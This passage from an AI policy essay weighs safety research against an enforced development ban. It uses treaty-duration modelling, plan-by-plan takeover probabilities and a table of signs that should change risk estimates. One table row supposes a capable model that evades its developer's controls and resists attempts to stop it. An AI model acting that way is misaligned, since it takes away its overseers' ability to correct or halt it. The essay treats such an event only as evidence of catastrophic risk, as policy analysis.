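| Research also prevents lesser harms worth 0.4 points | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| A failed ban raises the danger by a fifth | 0.44 | 0.49 |

A single value of *e* also leaves out the effect of time. In Gan's model of an agreement between the two countries, each keeps its promise only while the other could respond in time to cheating. At first, a rival that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, this lead falls to less than 6 months after two years, although neither country's AI has visibly improved. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These figures depend on chosen inputs and don't predict how long a real treaty would last, but they are a good reason to give a permanent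 ban a lower *e* than a two-year pause.

The most important omission is that governments can adopt both policies. If research removes a share *r* of the danger in a case and an enforced ban removes a share *b*, adding the ban to the research removes a further

$$e \times b \times (1 - r)$$

of the danger in that case. Summed over the cases, that comes to 5.13*e* points for the believer and 2.61*e* for the skeptic. At an *e* of 0.1, the two policies together remove 2.6 points for the believer, compared with 2.1 for research alone and 0.7 for the ban alone. If the ban costs 1 point, it is worth adding when *e* is above 0.19 for the believer or 0.38 for the skeptic.

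This sum treats the policies as independent, but they can strengthen each other. In Gan's agreement, a verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research makes cooperation safer and extends it from about 19 months to 25. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a company that first spends all its computation on safety, then follows its original development path. Because its stock of chips keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In the main example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. But the loss to customers is large, since they go without everything they would have received in the first two years, or 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

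Charbel Raphael does a similar sum with Greenblatt's plans, which range from a strong international effort (Plan A) to almost no effort (Plan E). Multiplying the probability of each plan by the chance of takeover under it gives a total of about 38 percent. Plan D, in which a small team inside a company does what it can with little support, has a 45 percent chance of takeover, and Plan A has 7 percent. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore remove

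$$0.10 \times (0.45 - 0.07) = 3.8 \text{ points}$$

That is more risk than research alone removes for the believer, though the starting estimate of the danger is much higher. The calculation also treats political effort as making technical work more effective, which is closer to how the policies interact than treating them as alternatives.

### Policies that do not depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on a forecast. Some, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can negotiate, are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unfamiliar method. To fund testing, the US think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. In the model, better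 testing can raise both the share that research removes and the chance of enforcing a ban, so the believer and the skeptic can both support it.

The value of other policies depends on when powerful AI arrives. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it is close, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if it is not. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives more specific examples. Supporting candidates for junior political office is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they have time to reach higher office. Detailed plans that use only techniques available now are worth most if it arrives soon.

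Sarma and colleagues would also tie each policy to the event that makes it necessary. Security measures should respond to what a system can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping displaced workers, but only if they have already set up the programs. Sarma and colleagues admit that many preparations would not be ready in time if human-level AI arrived within a few years. This is a reason to begin with measures that take only months, such as hiring testers.

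### Signs that should change the numbers

New evidence about feasibility should usually change how much someone spends more than which policy they prefer. Suppose an AI system completes a year-long, open-ended project without help, and the skeptic considers this three times as likely in the first case as in any other. The probability of the first case rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the other three shrink in proportion. The value of research then rises from 1.0 to 1.3 points, and the value of a ban that is certain to hold rises from 3.3 to 4.25, but the break-even value of *e* only moves from 0.30 to 0.31. By contrast, if a successful inspection trial raises *e* from 0.1 to 0.4, the ban becomes four times as valuable and overtakes research.

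Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events should make planners revise their assumptions. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The second could come soon, since Anthropic estimated that about a quarter of its own research was already automated in August.

They warn against using such signs as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what they mean once a system reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, in early 2026 their own list put leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2. By November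 the best models had nearly solved it, but that didn't settle whether AGI was close.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more favorable to thresholds. It recommends that, if slowing AI becomes necessary, governments specify in advance the level of automated AI research likely to create severe risks, and change the incentives of companies that exceed it. A fixed threshold does make it harder for a government to keep finding reasons to wait. A reasonable compromise is to have a sign automatically trigger a review with a deadline, and to limit other automatic action to narrow, reversible steps such as stopping one training run.

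| Observable sign | Input it should change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes open-ended projects lasting months, and outside experts judge the results good | Probability of the first case | Up |
| Much larger training runs improve only work that a program can check | Probability of the first case | Down; second and third up |
| A system that keeps learning after release handles a changing job much better than present models | Probability of the second case | Up |
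| A new method matches leading models with a small fraction of their computation | Probability of the third case; chance of enforcing a ban | Up; down |
| AI does most AI research, and progress speeds up as a result | Probability of the fourth case; chance of enforcing a ban | Both down |
| A safety method developed on language models works on a different kind of AI | Share research removes in the second and third cases | Up |
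| Safety methods that worked on one generation of models fail on the next | Share research removes in the first case | Down |
| US and Chinese inspectors find chips deliberately hidden from them in a trial | Chance of enforcing a ban | Up |
| A government hides a large computing site for a year before anyone finds it | Chance of enforcing a ban | Down |
| A capable model evades its developer's controls and resists attempts to stop it | Chance of catastrophe | Up |
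| Several generations of more capable models pass tests that could have exposed bad goals | Chance of catastrophe | Down |
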